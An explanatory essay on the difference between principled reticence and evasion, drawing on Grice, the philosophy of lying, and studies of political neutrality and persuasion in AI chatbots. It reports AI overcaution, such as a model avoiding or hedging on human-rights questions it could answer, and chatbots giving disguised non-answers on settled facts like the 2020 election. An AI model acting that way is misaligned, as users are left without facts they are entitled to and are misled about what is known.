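# When declining to take a side is honest, and when it is evasion

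## What it means to withhold a verdict

To withhold a verdict is to reply to a question without answering it directly. Teachers, judges, doctors, civil servants and AI chatbots all do this at times. Some have a good reason, such as the duties of an office, while others know the answer but would rather not say it.

Someone discussing American politics might be asked who won the 2020 presidential election, whether abortion should be legal, or whether the government should raise the minimum wage. In each case they can give a verdict, openly decline to give one, or say something that sounds like an answer but isn't. The replies below are invented examples of each kind.

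| Question | Verdict | Open declining | Only looks like an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who won the 2020 election? | "Joe Biden." | "I don't answer questions about elections." | "Congress certified a result, and many people still have concerns about the vote." |
| Should abortion be legal? | "Yes, in the first months of pregnancy." | "I have a view, but I keep it to myself at work." | "It's a deeply personal matter, and the law differs from state to state." |
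| Should the government raise the minimum wage? | "Yes, by a dollar or two." | "I'd rather not say, but I can tell you what the research covers." | "Workers deserve a decent living, and small firms need room to grow." |

Evidence settles who won the 2020 election. Biden beat Donald Trump, and repeated audits and recounts found no significant fraud, as Weissert reported in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (2026). The abortion question depends largely on what people think is right. The minimum wage question involves both evidence and values, since it depends on how a higher wage affects jobs and incomes and on how much those effects matter.

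Real replies can be harder to classify than made-up ones. In 2026 senators asked Kyle Reardon, Trump's nominee for a federal judgeship in Alaska, to state in writing whether Trump lost in 2020. *List of Democrats voting for Trump-appointed judge who dodged 2020 question* (Hanson, 2026) reports that Reardon did not say yes, but wrote that Biden "received a majority of electoral college votes" and served as president from January 2021 to January 2025. Both statements are true, and together they come very close to a verdict. Some readers will take them as a yes in legal language, while others will wonder why he did not say yes. A single system can also give more than one kind of reply. In September 2026 the US government's chatbot on America.gov gave some users the electoral count, 306 to 232, and told others that it did not provide "political commentary", as Lotz found in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot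 who won in 2020* (2026).

A *verdict* is a direct answer to the question, such as "yes", "no" or "the second option is better". *Hedging* means giving a verdict with a limit on it, such as "probably yes" or "yes, if the rise is small". An honest hedge is still an answer, and it shows the listener how far to trust it. But a hedge can also understate what the speaker knows, as when someone who has no doubt that Biden won says "Biden probably won".

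*Open declining* means saying plainly that one will not give a verdict. The speaker may still give a lot of information, as in the minimum wage reply above. A *refusal*, in the narrow sense, is open declining with nothing added. A *disguised non-answer* is a reply that looks like an answer but is not one, and the speaker does not say so.

Those terms describe the form of a reply, but judging it requires two more. *Principled reticence* is withholding a verdict for a reason that the speaker could state openly, applies consistently, and does not use to mislead the listener. *Evasion* is avoiding a question in a way that hides the avoidance, the real reason for it, or a known answer. Disguised non-answers are evasive because they hide the avoidance, but openly declining can be evasive too. An official who says "that's too complicated to go into" when she is actually afraid of her boss declines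 openly but hides her reason.

### Lying and misleading

Most evasive replies contain no lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition: to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. Because the definition depends on the speaker's belief, a person can repeat a falsehood in good faith without lying, or lie by saying something true that they think is false.

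It also follows that a true statement that the speaker believes cannot be a lie, even if the speaker means to deceive with it. In a standard example, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call her reply a *palter*, or simply misleading. A minority call it a lie because they count any statement made to deceive as one. The narrower usage is more common, and it is more useful here because it separates lying from misleading, and a withheld verdict can involve either.

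Deception is broader than lying. On the traditional account, it means intentionally causing someone to hold a belief that one knows or believes to be false, which a person can do by staying silent or by packing a suitcase to suggest a trip. Philosophers disagree about whether it also includes keeping someone ignorant. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan classed preventing a person from gaining a true belief as "negative" deception. The opposing view, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that ignorance differs from error, as not knowing the capital of Estonia differs from thinking it is Riga. If that is right, a speaker who openly declines to say whether abortion should be legal keeps the listener ignorant of her opinion but deceives nobody. This view is attractive, and it explains why openly declining usually seems more honest than replying vaguely. Even on this view, though,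 a speaker who stays silent in order to create a false belief is deceiving the listener.

People can also mislead without meaning to. In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, the philosopher Jennifer Saul (2021) describes a public health official who truthfully announces that confirmed COVID-19 cases are falling. He knows that tests are in short supply, but he has not considered that many listeners will conclude that the disease is receding. Saul calls this negligent misleading, which means making a claim without enough care about what people are likely to infer from it.

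Saul's main real-life example is the 2020 election. Benford's law is a statistical rule about how often each digit appears in certain sets of numbers, and investigators sometimes treat departures from it as a sign of fraud. Biden's precinct totals in key states did depart from the first-digit version of the rule. This was not evidence of fraud, because precincts are too small for the rule to apply to first digits, and their partisan make-up shapes the totals. But the totals were accurate, and an expert named Mebane had truthfully written in 2006 that the test deserved to be taken seriously. People who believed the election was stolen combined these two truths to support their claim. In November 2020 Mebane wrote a new paper saying that the first digits of precinct counts are useless for diagnosing fraud. Saul concludes that experts are responsible for more than the truth of what they say,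 and that they sometimes need to step in when others misuse their statements.

### How a thin reply conveys something false

The standard explanation of how true words can mislead comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. In conversation, Grice argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975), people normally assume that the other party is cooperating. His *cooperative principle* tells speakers to make the contribution that the purpose of the exchange requires at that point. More specific rules, which he called maxims, fall under it. The maxim of quantity asks speakers to be as informative as the exchange requires, and the maxim of relation asks them to be relevant. (Two further groups concern truthfulness and clarity.)

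In an example from Grice, a driver standing beside a stopped car says that he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. She has not said that the garage is open, but her remark would be irrelevant if she thought it was shut, so the driver concludes that it is open, or at least that it may be. Grice called this kind of unstated meaning an *implicature*, which is what a statement leads a listener to infer beyond its literal content. If the passer-by knows that the garage closed an hour ago, her reply is literally true but misleads the driver into walking there for nothing.

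The listener starts from what the speaker said and assumes she is cooperating. He sees that her words fit that assumption only if she believes something further. She can expect him to work this out and does nothing to stop him, so she has conveyed that further belief without saying it.

Another of Grice's examples comes closer to a withheld verdict. Two people are planning a trip to France, and one wants to visit a friend on the way. He asks where the friend lives, and the other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." Both know he needs a more specific answer. The charitable explanation is that she doesn't know the town, so her reply conveys that. If she does know, her reply is true but misleads him about what she knows. Answering "People still disagree about that" when asked who won in 2020 works the same way. A listener who assumes the speaker is being cooperative will conclude that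 the speaker has no firmer answer, and perhaps that nobody does.

Grice listed four ways of failing to meet a maxim, and they correspond fairly well to the ways of not giving a verdict:

- A speaker may quietly *violate* the maxim, which is liable to mislead. Disguised non-answers belong here.
- She may *opt out*, making it plain that she will not cooperate as the maxim requires. Grice's example is "my lips are sealed", a case of open declining.
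- She may face a *clash*, as when she cannot say more without going beyond her evidence. A speaker who really does not know the town is in this position.
- She may *flout* the maxim so blatantly that the listener looks for another message. A teacher whose reference for a philosophy job mentions only the candidate's good English and regular attendance is telling the reader that the candidate is no good at philosophy.

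A non-answer that openly flouts the expectation of a full reply can be more honest than it looks. If everybody in the room can see that the speaker left something out and can guess what it was, the speaker has misled nobody there. Reardon's reply may have worked like that for senators who had watched other nominees handle the same question. A member of the public who saw only that reply would have had less basis for guessing what was left out.

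A speaker can also cancel an implicature. The traveller could have said "somewhere in the South of France; I know the town, but she asked me not to pass it on". The listener still wouldn't learn where she lives, but he wouldn't be misled into thinking the traveller didn't know the town. An added clause like this is often the only difference between a disguised non-answer and openly declining to answer.

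### Is misleading better than lying?

Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that misleading someone is no better than lying to them if everything else is equal, though many people feel it is at least a little better. Outside some very special contexts, she says, a person who feels the need to deceive might as well lie. Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, reduces her case to two premises. The first is that if the distinction matters, it must be because lying and misleading differ in outcome, motive or method. The second is that outcome and motive can be identical, and the difference in method carries no moral weight. One of Barber's examples is a man who has sabotaged someone else's parachute. When asked whether he packed it properly, he rolls his eyes and says that no, he just stuffed it in. His words are true, but his sarcasm conveys the opposite. He seems to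 deserve no more credit than a man who simply says yes.

Defenders of the distinction between lying and misleading sometimes reply that a misled listener shares the blame because he drew the false conclusion himself. Saul answers that a mugger is no less guilty when the victim wandered carelessly through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet. The reviewer of her 2012 book *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds the comparison uneasy, because the listener has to form the false belief, whereas the victim of a mugging need not do anything.

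Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, defends the distinction between lying and misleading by their effects on trust. Someone caught lying loses credibility in both what she asserts and what she implies, whereas someone caught misleading loses it only in what she implies, so other people can still rely on her answers to direct questions. His example is a British television interview in which Jeremy Paxman put the same yes-or-no question to Michael Howard, a former Home Secretary, twelve times in two minutes. Howard never answered yes or no. The repetition exposed his attempt to mislead, but Webber thinks it may even have strengthened his reputation for not telling outright lies. Barber doubts that any moral ranking follows from this asymmetry. Every killing with a Luger is a killing with a gun, and not every killing with a gun is a killing with a Luger, but that does not make killing with a Luger worse.

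Berstler argues in *What's the Good of Language?* that a shared convention of truthfulness gives words their meanings, and that liars unfairly break this convention while misleaders keep to it. *Better lie* argues, contrary to the usual view, that misleading is generally worse than lying because it exploits the listener's willingness to work out what the speaker means. Barber would replace the distinction between lying and misleading with a category of dishonest speech that covers whatever a speaker expresses, whether stated or insinuated.

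Webber's argument is strongest where the listener can ask another question, as Paxman did eleven times. Someone reading a written statement cannot, so misleading has less of an advantage over lying there. The dispute is over whether lying or misleading is worse, but Saul, Webber and Barber all treat deliberate misleading as deception, so a literally true reply can still be deceptive.

### The same words, honest and dishonest

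Wording alone rarely shows whether a speaker is being evasive. An economist who has read the research on minimum wages and cannot make up her mind can truthfully say "it is a complex issue", and her listener learns that an informed person is undecided. As a reply to "who won in 2020?", the same sentence suggests a doubt about the result that the audits and recounts do not support. Whether that reply is evasive also depends on what the speaker knows. A visitor who has never followed American politics might give it in good faith and simply be wrong, but an official who had supervised a recount would not have the excuse of ignorance.

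"I would rather not say" is more open, but it varies in the same way. A doctor who says it about abortion truthfully tells her patient that she is keeping an opinion to herself. If the recount official says it about 2020, she has opted out in Grice's sense and made no claim about the result. Her listeners will still wonder why she held back something so easy to say, and they may naturally guess that she doubts the count. If she doesn't doubt it and can see them drawing that conclusion, her silence helps mislead them.

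A reply can be evasive even when the question is hard. If a senator has already decided to vote against a higher minimum wage but tells a reporter only that it is a complex issue, his statement is true, but he is using it to conceal his view. An undecided economist could honestly give the same reply because she would be reporting what she thinks.

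## Reasons for keeping a verdict back

An economist who has not made up her mind has no verdict to give. But most people who decline to take a side have an opinion or could form one, so they need another reason to keep it to themselves. The usual reasons are respect for the listener's judgment, a role that serves people on all sides, and lack of competence. AI systems have a fourth reason, which is the number of people a single system can influence.

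### Respect for the listener's judgment

Someone deciding how to vote on an abortion measure may want help thinking it through without being told what to conclude. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) give moral reasons for political neutrality, including that it supports people's freedom to decide for themselves, acknowledges that values conflict and respects different viewpoints equally. They add that it is hard to know which viewpoint is best, and that people can reasonably disagree.

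Respect for the listener's judgment is a good reason to withhold a verdict on evaluative questions, where the answer depends on what the listener cares about. It is a weaker reason when the listener has asked for advice. A patient who asks her doctor "what would you do?" can weigh his opinion against her own, and assuming that she would simply adopt it isn't very respectful. Respect for her judgment allows the doctor to hold back but doesn't require him to.

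It gives almost no reason to withhold facts. A voter can't judge how a candidate behaved after the 2020 election without knowing who won. Stray (2025) points out in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that a developer could penalise a chatbot during training for every change in users' voting intentions, so that it has no effect on how anyone votes. But this training would treat good and bad reasons for changing one's mind alike, so the chatbot might hide crucial information, or even lie, to keep a user's opinion from changing.

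### Roles that serve people on all sides

A civil servant who tells the public which party deserves to win gives the other party's supporters a reason to doubt that she will treat them fairly. A teacher who shares his opinions in class is speaking to pupils who can't walk out and whose work he marks. A reporter who endorses a candidate makes it harder for the other side to trust her account of the campaign. Judges have a related duty not to prejudge cases.

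The best-known statement of this idea for universities is the *Kalven Report* (1967). George Beadle, the president of the University of Chicago, had asked a faculty committee under Harry Kalven Jr. to set out the university's role in political and social action. The committee wrote that the university "is the home and sponsor of critics; it is not itself the ..." This restraint applies to the institution and leaves its professors and students free to take sides. It also has limits. The university describes the report as a commitment to both academic freedom and institutional neutrality, and the experience the committee reviewed included the university's defence of academic freedom in an inquiry by state legislators.

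Fisher and colleagues compare AI models with universities, the media and government, all of which serve the public. The comparison with a university is imperfect, because when a university stays silent, its hundreds of professors can still speak. A chatbot can only do something similar by setting out the arguments that critics on each side would make.

People whose job is to serve those on different sides of a question have a reason to keep back their own verdict on it, unless the job requires them to give one. An election official has to say who won, and a biology teacher has to say that species evolve, even if some parents object.

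### Lack of competence

Lack of competence can be a reason to withhold a verdict on any kind of question, but it applies only to a particular speaker at a particular time. A heart surgeon who has not read the research on minimum wages can say "I don't know", and perhaps suggest somebody who does, but she is in no position to claim that nobody knows. The reason also stops being valid when the speaker could easily look up the answer, as a chatbot with web search usually can.

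A speaker may be competent to answer only part of a question. A labour economist may know how a higher minimum wage affects employment but have no special authority on how many lost jobs would be too many. She can give a verdict on the first point and leave the second to her listener.

Just before the US midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates and making mistakes about voting. A system that often gets polling places wrong has good reason to send voters to an official source, but it should still say who won a past election.

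### The reach of a single AI system

A columnist who endorses a candidate competes with other columnists, but a popular chatbot can give the same opinion in millions of private conversations with nobody else there to dispute it. McQue cites Pew Research Center figures showing that about half of American adults use chatbots and about 42% of those users search for information with them. How much a chatbot's lean matters depends partly on how far these conversations change people's minds.

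In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues recruited more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 presidential election and randomly assigned each to a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. The larger shift was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, according to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026). In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect lasted a month. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the results may not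 carry over to ordinary politics.

The other study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in *Science*, covered 76,977 people in the UK, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. The researchers told each model to argue for a set position, then compared participants' views with those of a control group. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best of the eight strategies they tried, moving opinion by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. The researchers estimated that an AI built for maximum persuasion would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they disagreed at the start, but that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

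In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people and found AI 4.6 points more persuasive than elite competitive debaters. Among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

All these researchers gave people a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups, and everyone used a custom chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups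 used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy. The quiet persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single conversation by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, the shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The main obstacle was that the subject seldom came up. Four in ten people in the first group never saw the chatbot mention basic income, and even those who did changed their minds much less than people who had the open conversation. This makes the argument from scale weaker for remarks a chatbot slips into other conversations, and stronger for conversations in which a user raises a political question and stays to discuss it.

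None of these experiments isolated the effect of a short verdict such as "vote yes". An early 2024 experiment by Potter and colleagues, which Stray describes, comes closer. The researchers told several models to discuss politics and include their "own subjective thoughts", but did not tell them to persuade anyone. Users of all political leanings still became up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Biden. That is some reason for a widely used chatbot not to share its opinions on candidates and contested policies.

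Keeping quiet about values may also help a chatbot correct factual errors. DiGiuseppe and Robison, in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), had ChatGPT try to talk people out of economic misconceptions, and found it less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. A chatbot that endorses a party might therefore be less able to convince the other party's supporters of a fact.

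Reaching millions of people does not justify a chatbot withholding facts, since keeping them uninformed also has a large effect. Leaving out the verdict also does not make a reply neutral. In the *Science* experiments, the number of factual claims was a major source of AI's persuasive power, so a reply that gives ten facts for one side and two for the other could persuade without stating a conclusion.

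### Silence, the status quo and the limits of neutrality

Critics of neutrality point out that silence influences people too. If a chatbot declines to say whether a strike is justified, some users may take that as a sign that it isn't. AI companies also gain power from deciding when their models stay silent. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that in a contest where both sides use the same AI, its developer could tilt the outcome by choosing which positions the model will and won't argue for.

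A related objection is that neutrality implicitly favours the stronger side. Fisher and colleagues accept this, and cite arguments that neutrality can make racism in the United States worse or benefit the stronger nation in an international conflict. The objection is strongest against people who could change the outcome. A government that stays neutral while one country invades another is withholding help it could have given, whereas a librarian who doesn't say whether to raise the minimum wage is withholding much less, particularly if she finds the reader the best research on both sides.

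Fisher and colleagues go further and argue that complete neutrality is impossible. A moderate position between left and right is still a political position, and neutrality favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility. Neutrality is also hard to verify, because nobody can fully predict the consequences of a reply or be certain of the intentions behind it. AI adds technical problems. Developers train models on human writing and human ratings, both of which can be slanted, and because a model's output is partly random, a model that is balanced on average can still give a biased reply.

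These objections work well against anyone who claims to have no influence at all. They are weaker as an argument for giving verdicts, because a verdict also influences people, usually more directly. Fisher and colleagues themselves conclude that neutrality is worth approximating, and borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that it can be a matter of degree.

### Ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues describe eight techniques, four of which concern individual replies.

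| Technique | What the AI does | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to respond | Users can easily recognise it | Users get no help, and may miss facts they need, such as their legal rights |
| Avoidance | Gives related information but no direct answer | Users learn something | The reply can confuse people or carry a subtle slant |
| Reasonable pluralism | Presents all the reasonable viewpoints | Users see a wide range of arguments | Replies get long, and weak views can look as credible as strong ones |
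| Output transparency | Gives a slanted answer and labels it as slanted | Users can allow for the slant | The answer may still sway them |

The technique of reasonable pluralism takes its name from John Rawls, who thought that free societies would always contain conflicting but reasonable views. Rawls left "reasonable" vague, so a developer who uses the technique has to decide which views qualify.

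Avoidance is the hardest of the four to reconcile with honesty. In one example, a user asks what percentage of the budget should go to schools, and the model replies that schools serve students between the ages of 5 and 18. This is a disguised non-answer unless the model adds that it won't recommend a figure. Replying that schools currently receive 30% might leave the user thinking that 30% is about right.

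Refusal has a different weakness. Fisher and colleagues warn that one-sided refusals can make a system biased even when each refusal looks neutral by itself. A chatbot might, for example, refuse to criticise one party's candidates but readily criticise the other's, and a user who sees only her own conversation would have little chance of noticing.

The other four techniques apply to whole systems or to the AI market. A developer can make a model respond the same way to every user. Alternatively, the model can mirror each user's politics, which gives users more control but may reinforce their biases. The developer can also publish the model's known leanings, perhaps on a "political nutrition label". The last technique relies on many systems with different biases existing side by side, as newspapers do.

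Fisher and colleagues also checked which techniques four models used. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3% of its replies to questions of political opinion, and directly answered 88.6% of practical questions about voting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more cautious, sometimes excessively. On questions drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the researchers thought a model should simply answer, it presented several viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question another 16.7%. These figures are rough, because GPT-4o classified the replies and human checkers agreed with only 75% of a small sample of its labels. Newer models have also since replaced these. Still, the results illustrate how models that present several viewpoints on matters of opinion can also do so on questions that don't call for it.

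### Maximum equal approval

Stray proposes judging neutrality by how people on each side react. Under his rule, *maximum equal approval*, an AI should give the answer that an equal percentage of people on each side say fairly includes their perspective, with that percentage as high as possible.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for choosing a neutral reply. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' average approval of a reply, from 0 to 1. The rule first discards any reply if another scores higher with one side and at least as high with the other. From the remaining replies, which economists call a Pareto frontier, it selects the one with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|. Without the first step, the rule could select a reply that both sides hate equally, since that reply would also have no gap.

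In a test of the rule, 7,434 Americans rated AI replies on 20 divisive issues, including abortion and gun control. Replies that argued the conservative side averaged 0.74 among conservatives and 0.48 among liberals, while replies that argued the liberal side averaged 0.75 among liberals and 0.47 among conservatives. A balanced reply, with a short paragraph for each side, averaged 0.68 among conservatives and 0.69 among liberals. Both groups rated it slightly below replies that argued their own side but well above replies that argued the other. Under the rule, the balanced reply won on 60% of the issues.

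Some critics object that treating two sides equally preserves existing inequalities of power. Stray and colleagues answer that their rule gives a minority's approval as much weight as a majority's, and that people often disagree about which side has more power. They also acknowledge that equal weighting will not always be right.

A more serious problem is that a false or misleading reply could win. Suppose one side accepts that Biden won in 2020 and the other believes the election was stolen. The scores below are invented.

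| Reply to "Who won the 2020 election?" | Approval from those who accept the result | Approval from those who reject it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Joe Biden. Audits and recounts found no significant fraud." | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| "Congress certified a result, and many people still have concerns about the vote." | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| "Donald Trump." | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

All three replies pass the first step, and the rule then selects the vague one, which hides a known answer. Measuring the gap as a ratio, or choosing the reply with the highest minimum score, gives the same result.

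Stray and colleagues anticipate part of this. They limited their study to questions about values, such as support for carbon taxes, rather than whether the climate is changing. They acknowledge that approval is not the same as truth, but they expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would push replies towards accuracy. They leave that for future research.

There is reason to doubt that people will notice false claims. In the contest between AI and human persuaders, listeners were about as likely to think they had been lied to whether few or many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate. Opponents might check each other's claims more carefully than those listeners did, but neither side has much motive to challenge a falsehood that both like, such as "firms can always pay for a higher minimum wage by cutting waste, so nobody loses".

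The rule works better if somebody removes the inaccurate and misleading replies before anyone compares approval scores. It could then help people find the fairest way to say that Biden won, perhaps by patiently explaining what the audits checked, but it could no longer determine whether they say so.

### Why the reasons seldom cover facts

Stating a well-supported fact rarely threatens what each of these reasons for restraint protects. People who hear who won an election can still decide for themselves what to think of the winner. An official who reports the count has not taken a side, even if one party dislikes the result.

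People who know an answer sometimes have good reason to withhold it. A doctor may owe a patient confidentiality about his diagnosis, and a chemist who knows how to make a nerve agent has excellent reasons not to explain it. They are justified in withholding the answer because disclosure would do harm, not because the subject is controversial. They can also say openly that they are declining to answer, without pretending that the answer is unknown.

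## Separating questions of fact from questions of value

The usual reasons for not taking a side justify withholding opinions much better than they justify withholding facts. To judge whether someone was right to withhold an answer, we should therefore first identify the kind of question they faced. A *factual question* is one that evidence about the world could settle, such as who won an election or whether a chemical causes cancer in rats. An *evaluative question* asks what is good, right or worth doing, such as whether losing a job is worse than being badly paid. Most policy questions are *mixed*, because their answers depend on both facts and values.

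Declining to take a side is easier to defend on questions of value than on questions of fact, because the listener can still consult her own values but may have no way to work out a missing fact by herself.

### Splitting a mixed question

Economists similarly distinguish positive economics, which studies what is, from normative economics, which concerns what ought to be. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1966, first published 1953), Milton Friedman pointed out that two people can agree on the consequences of a law and still disagree about whether to pass it, because one thinks the consequences are desirable on balance and the other doesn't.

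His point suggests a way to split a mixed question. The evaluative part is whatever people could still disagree about if they agreed on all the facts.

| Mixed question | Factual parts | Evaluative parts |
|---|---|---|
| Should the government raise the minimum wage? | How many workers would earn more? How many would lose their jobs? | How much do the losses count against the gains? |
| Should there be a carbon tax? | How far would it cut emissions? Who would pay most? | How much should people now give up for people later? |
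| Should the state execute murderers? | Does the death penalty deter murder? How often do courts convict the innocent? | Does anyone deserve to die? |

Suppose a state is considering raising its minimum wage from $10 to $11.25 an hour. In this invented example, 100,000 people work full time at the minimum, for 2,000 hours a year. If the wage goes up, 96,000 of them will keep their jobs and earn an extra $2,500 a year each, or $240 million in total. The other 4,000 will lose their jobs and $20,000 a year each, or $80 million in total.

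Ana and Ben accept all these figures. Ana counts every dollar equally. Ben thinks losing a whole income does far more harm than the dollar amount suggests, so he counts each dollar lost with a job as five.

| | Gains | Losses after weighting | Balance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $240 million | $80 million × 1 = $80 million | +$160 million | Yes |
| Ben | $240 million | $80 million × 5 = $400 million | −$160 million | No |

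If a lost dollar counts *w* times as much as a gained one, the gains are larger when 240 > 80*w*, or when *w* is below 3. A chatbot that doesn't want to recommend a policy could still report the gains and the job losses, and add that the gains outweigh the losses for anyone who counts a dollar lost with a job as less than three dollars of extra pay. The listener still has to do the weighing, but this is more useful to her than "it depends on your values" because she learns where the answer changes.

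Some people don't weigh the figures at all. One person may believe that paying anyone less than $11.25 is wrong even if a higher wage means fewer jobs, and another may believe that the government should not set wages. A reply that covers only dollars and jobs would leave out what matters most to each of them.

### Do people disagree about the facts or the values?

Friedman thought most disputes over economic policy among disinterested citizens came from different predictions, and he used the minimum wage as an example. He wrote that both sides wanted everyone to earn a living wage, but supporters expected a legal minimum to reduce poverty and opponents expected it to increase poverty by putting people out of work. If he was right, better evidence would bring the two sides much closer.

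Later surveys suggest that values matter more than he expected. Lennon, Teltser and colleagues (2023), in *How morality and efficiency shape public support for minimum wages*, asked 2,219 Americans to choose between a labour market with a minimum wage and one without. Each person made the choice four times with different unemployment figures, in which the minimum wage raised unemployment by zero to eight percentage points. About 42% chose the minimum wage every time and 27% rejected it every time, so more than two-thirds gave the same answer regardless of the figures.

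Agarwal and Fairris (2022), in *Political Commitment, Policy Consequences, and Moral Beliefs*, gave 2,242 Americans differing estimates of the effects of a minimum wage policy, including job losses of 1%, 10% or 20%. The estimates shifted people's level of support but rarely reversed it. Support shifted less among people with strong moral beliefs about the minimum wage that did not depend on its consequences. Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, surveyed specialists at 40 leading research universities and found that even their positions on policy were more closely related to their values than to their own estimates of the economic effects.

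Facts still affect which policies people support. In a Quebec survey, *The Demand for Economic Policies, Beliefs, and Willingness-to-Pay*, support for raising the minimum wage fell in all seven groups after people read information about the policy. Lennon and colleagues found that telling people that the job losses would fall disproportionately on women and racial minorities cut support for the minimum wage by almost 20 percentage points. Someone who reports how many jobs would be lost but not who would lose them may therefore strongly influence the listener's verdict without stating a view.

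The way a speaker expresses a figure can also favour one side. After California introduced a $20 minimum wage for fast-food workers, employment in the sector fell by an estimated 2.7% relative to the rest of the country, or about 18,000 jobs. According to a winter 2025–26 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supporters of minimum wages tend to quote the percentage, which sounds small, while opponents quote the number of jobs, which sounds large. The article opposes minimum wages, but this observation is fair to both sides. A speaker who wants to let listeners decide how much the job losses matter should give them both numbers.

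### Words that describe and judge at once

Some words make fact and value harder to separate because they both describe and judge. Philosophers call the ideas behind them *thick concepts*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts "bad", which barely describes an action, with "selfish", which applies only if the person put herself ahead of others to some degree. "Cruel" is another example, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* (2016) adds "murder" and "betray".

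Whether a prison's use of solitary confinement is cruel is hard to classify as a question of fact or of value, because the word "cruel" both describes and judges. Philosophers disagree about whether these two parts of its meaning can be separated even in principle. In *Separability and the Effect of Valence*, Willemsen and Reuter present what they describe as the first empirical study of the issue.

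A speaker often doesn't need to settle that dispute. He can report how long prisoners spend alone, what it does to them and whether the governor knew, and let the listener decide whether "cruel" is the right word. This works in borderline cases but becomes absurd in clear ones. If a man burns a cat for fun, a witness who describes the burning in detail but declines to call it cruel is being evasive, because nobody who understands the word could doubt that it applies.

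"Fraud" is also a term of condemnation, but its descriptive part is much more definite. In an election it usually means that somebody deliberately cast, altered or counted votes illegally, which investigators can check for. Disapproving of fraud doesn't make its existence a matter of opinion. But a voter who calls the 2020 election "a fraud" might be using the word more loosely, to mean that newspapers treated Trump unfairly. The best reply addresses both meanings. Audits and recounts found no significant fraud in the voting, and whether the coverage was fair is a separate question that depends partly on what one expects of newspapers.

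### How much evidence is enough?

A deeper objection is that even purely factual conclusions depend on values. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that because evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. He argued that this decision depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

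Rudner gave no formula, but a simple one captures the idea. Let *p* be the probability that the hypothesis is true, *A* the harm of accepting it if it is false, and *R* the harm of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*A*, and rejecting has an expected harm of *pR*, so accepting is better when *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *R*). If wrongly calling the drug safe is 99 times as bad as wrongly calling it dangerous, the scientist should be more than 99% sure before she calls it safe. If the two mistakes about the buckles are equally bad, being more than 50% sure is enough.

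Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that such choices arise well before a scientist reaches a conclusion. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed dioxin, an industrial pollutant, to rats for two years and examined their livers for tumours. A pathologist re-examined the same slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven more re-examined them in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three evaluations produced different tumour counts. The seven experts couldn't all agree, so they settled the classifications by majority vote.

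If pathologists count every borderline growth as cancer, they will probably make dioxin look more dangerous than it is, which could burden industry with needless rules. If they count none, they will probably make it look safer than it is, which could harm the public. Hiding the doses from them would normally help, but the livers at the two higher doses showed visible signs of poisoning, so the pathologists could tell which slides those were. Douglas concludes that they had to consider which mistake would be worse. Interpreting the results also had large consequences, since countries that assumed dioxin was harmless below some threshold allowed about 100 times as much of it in the environment as countries that did not.

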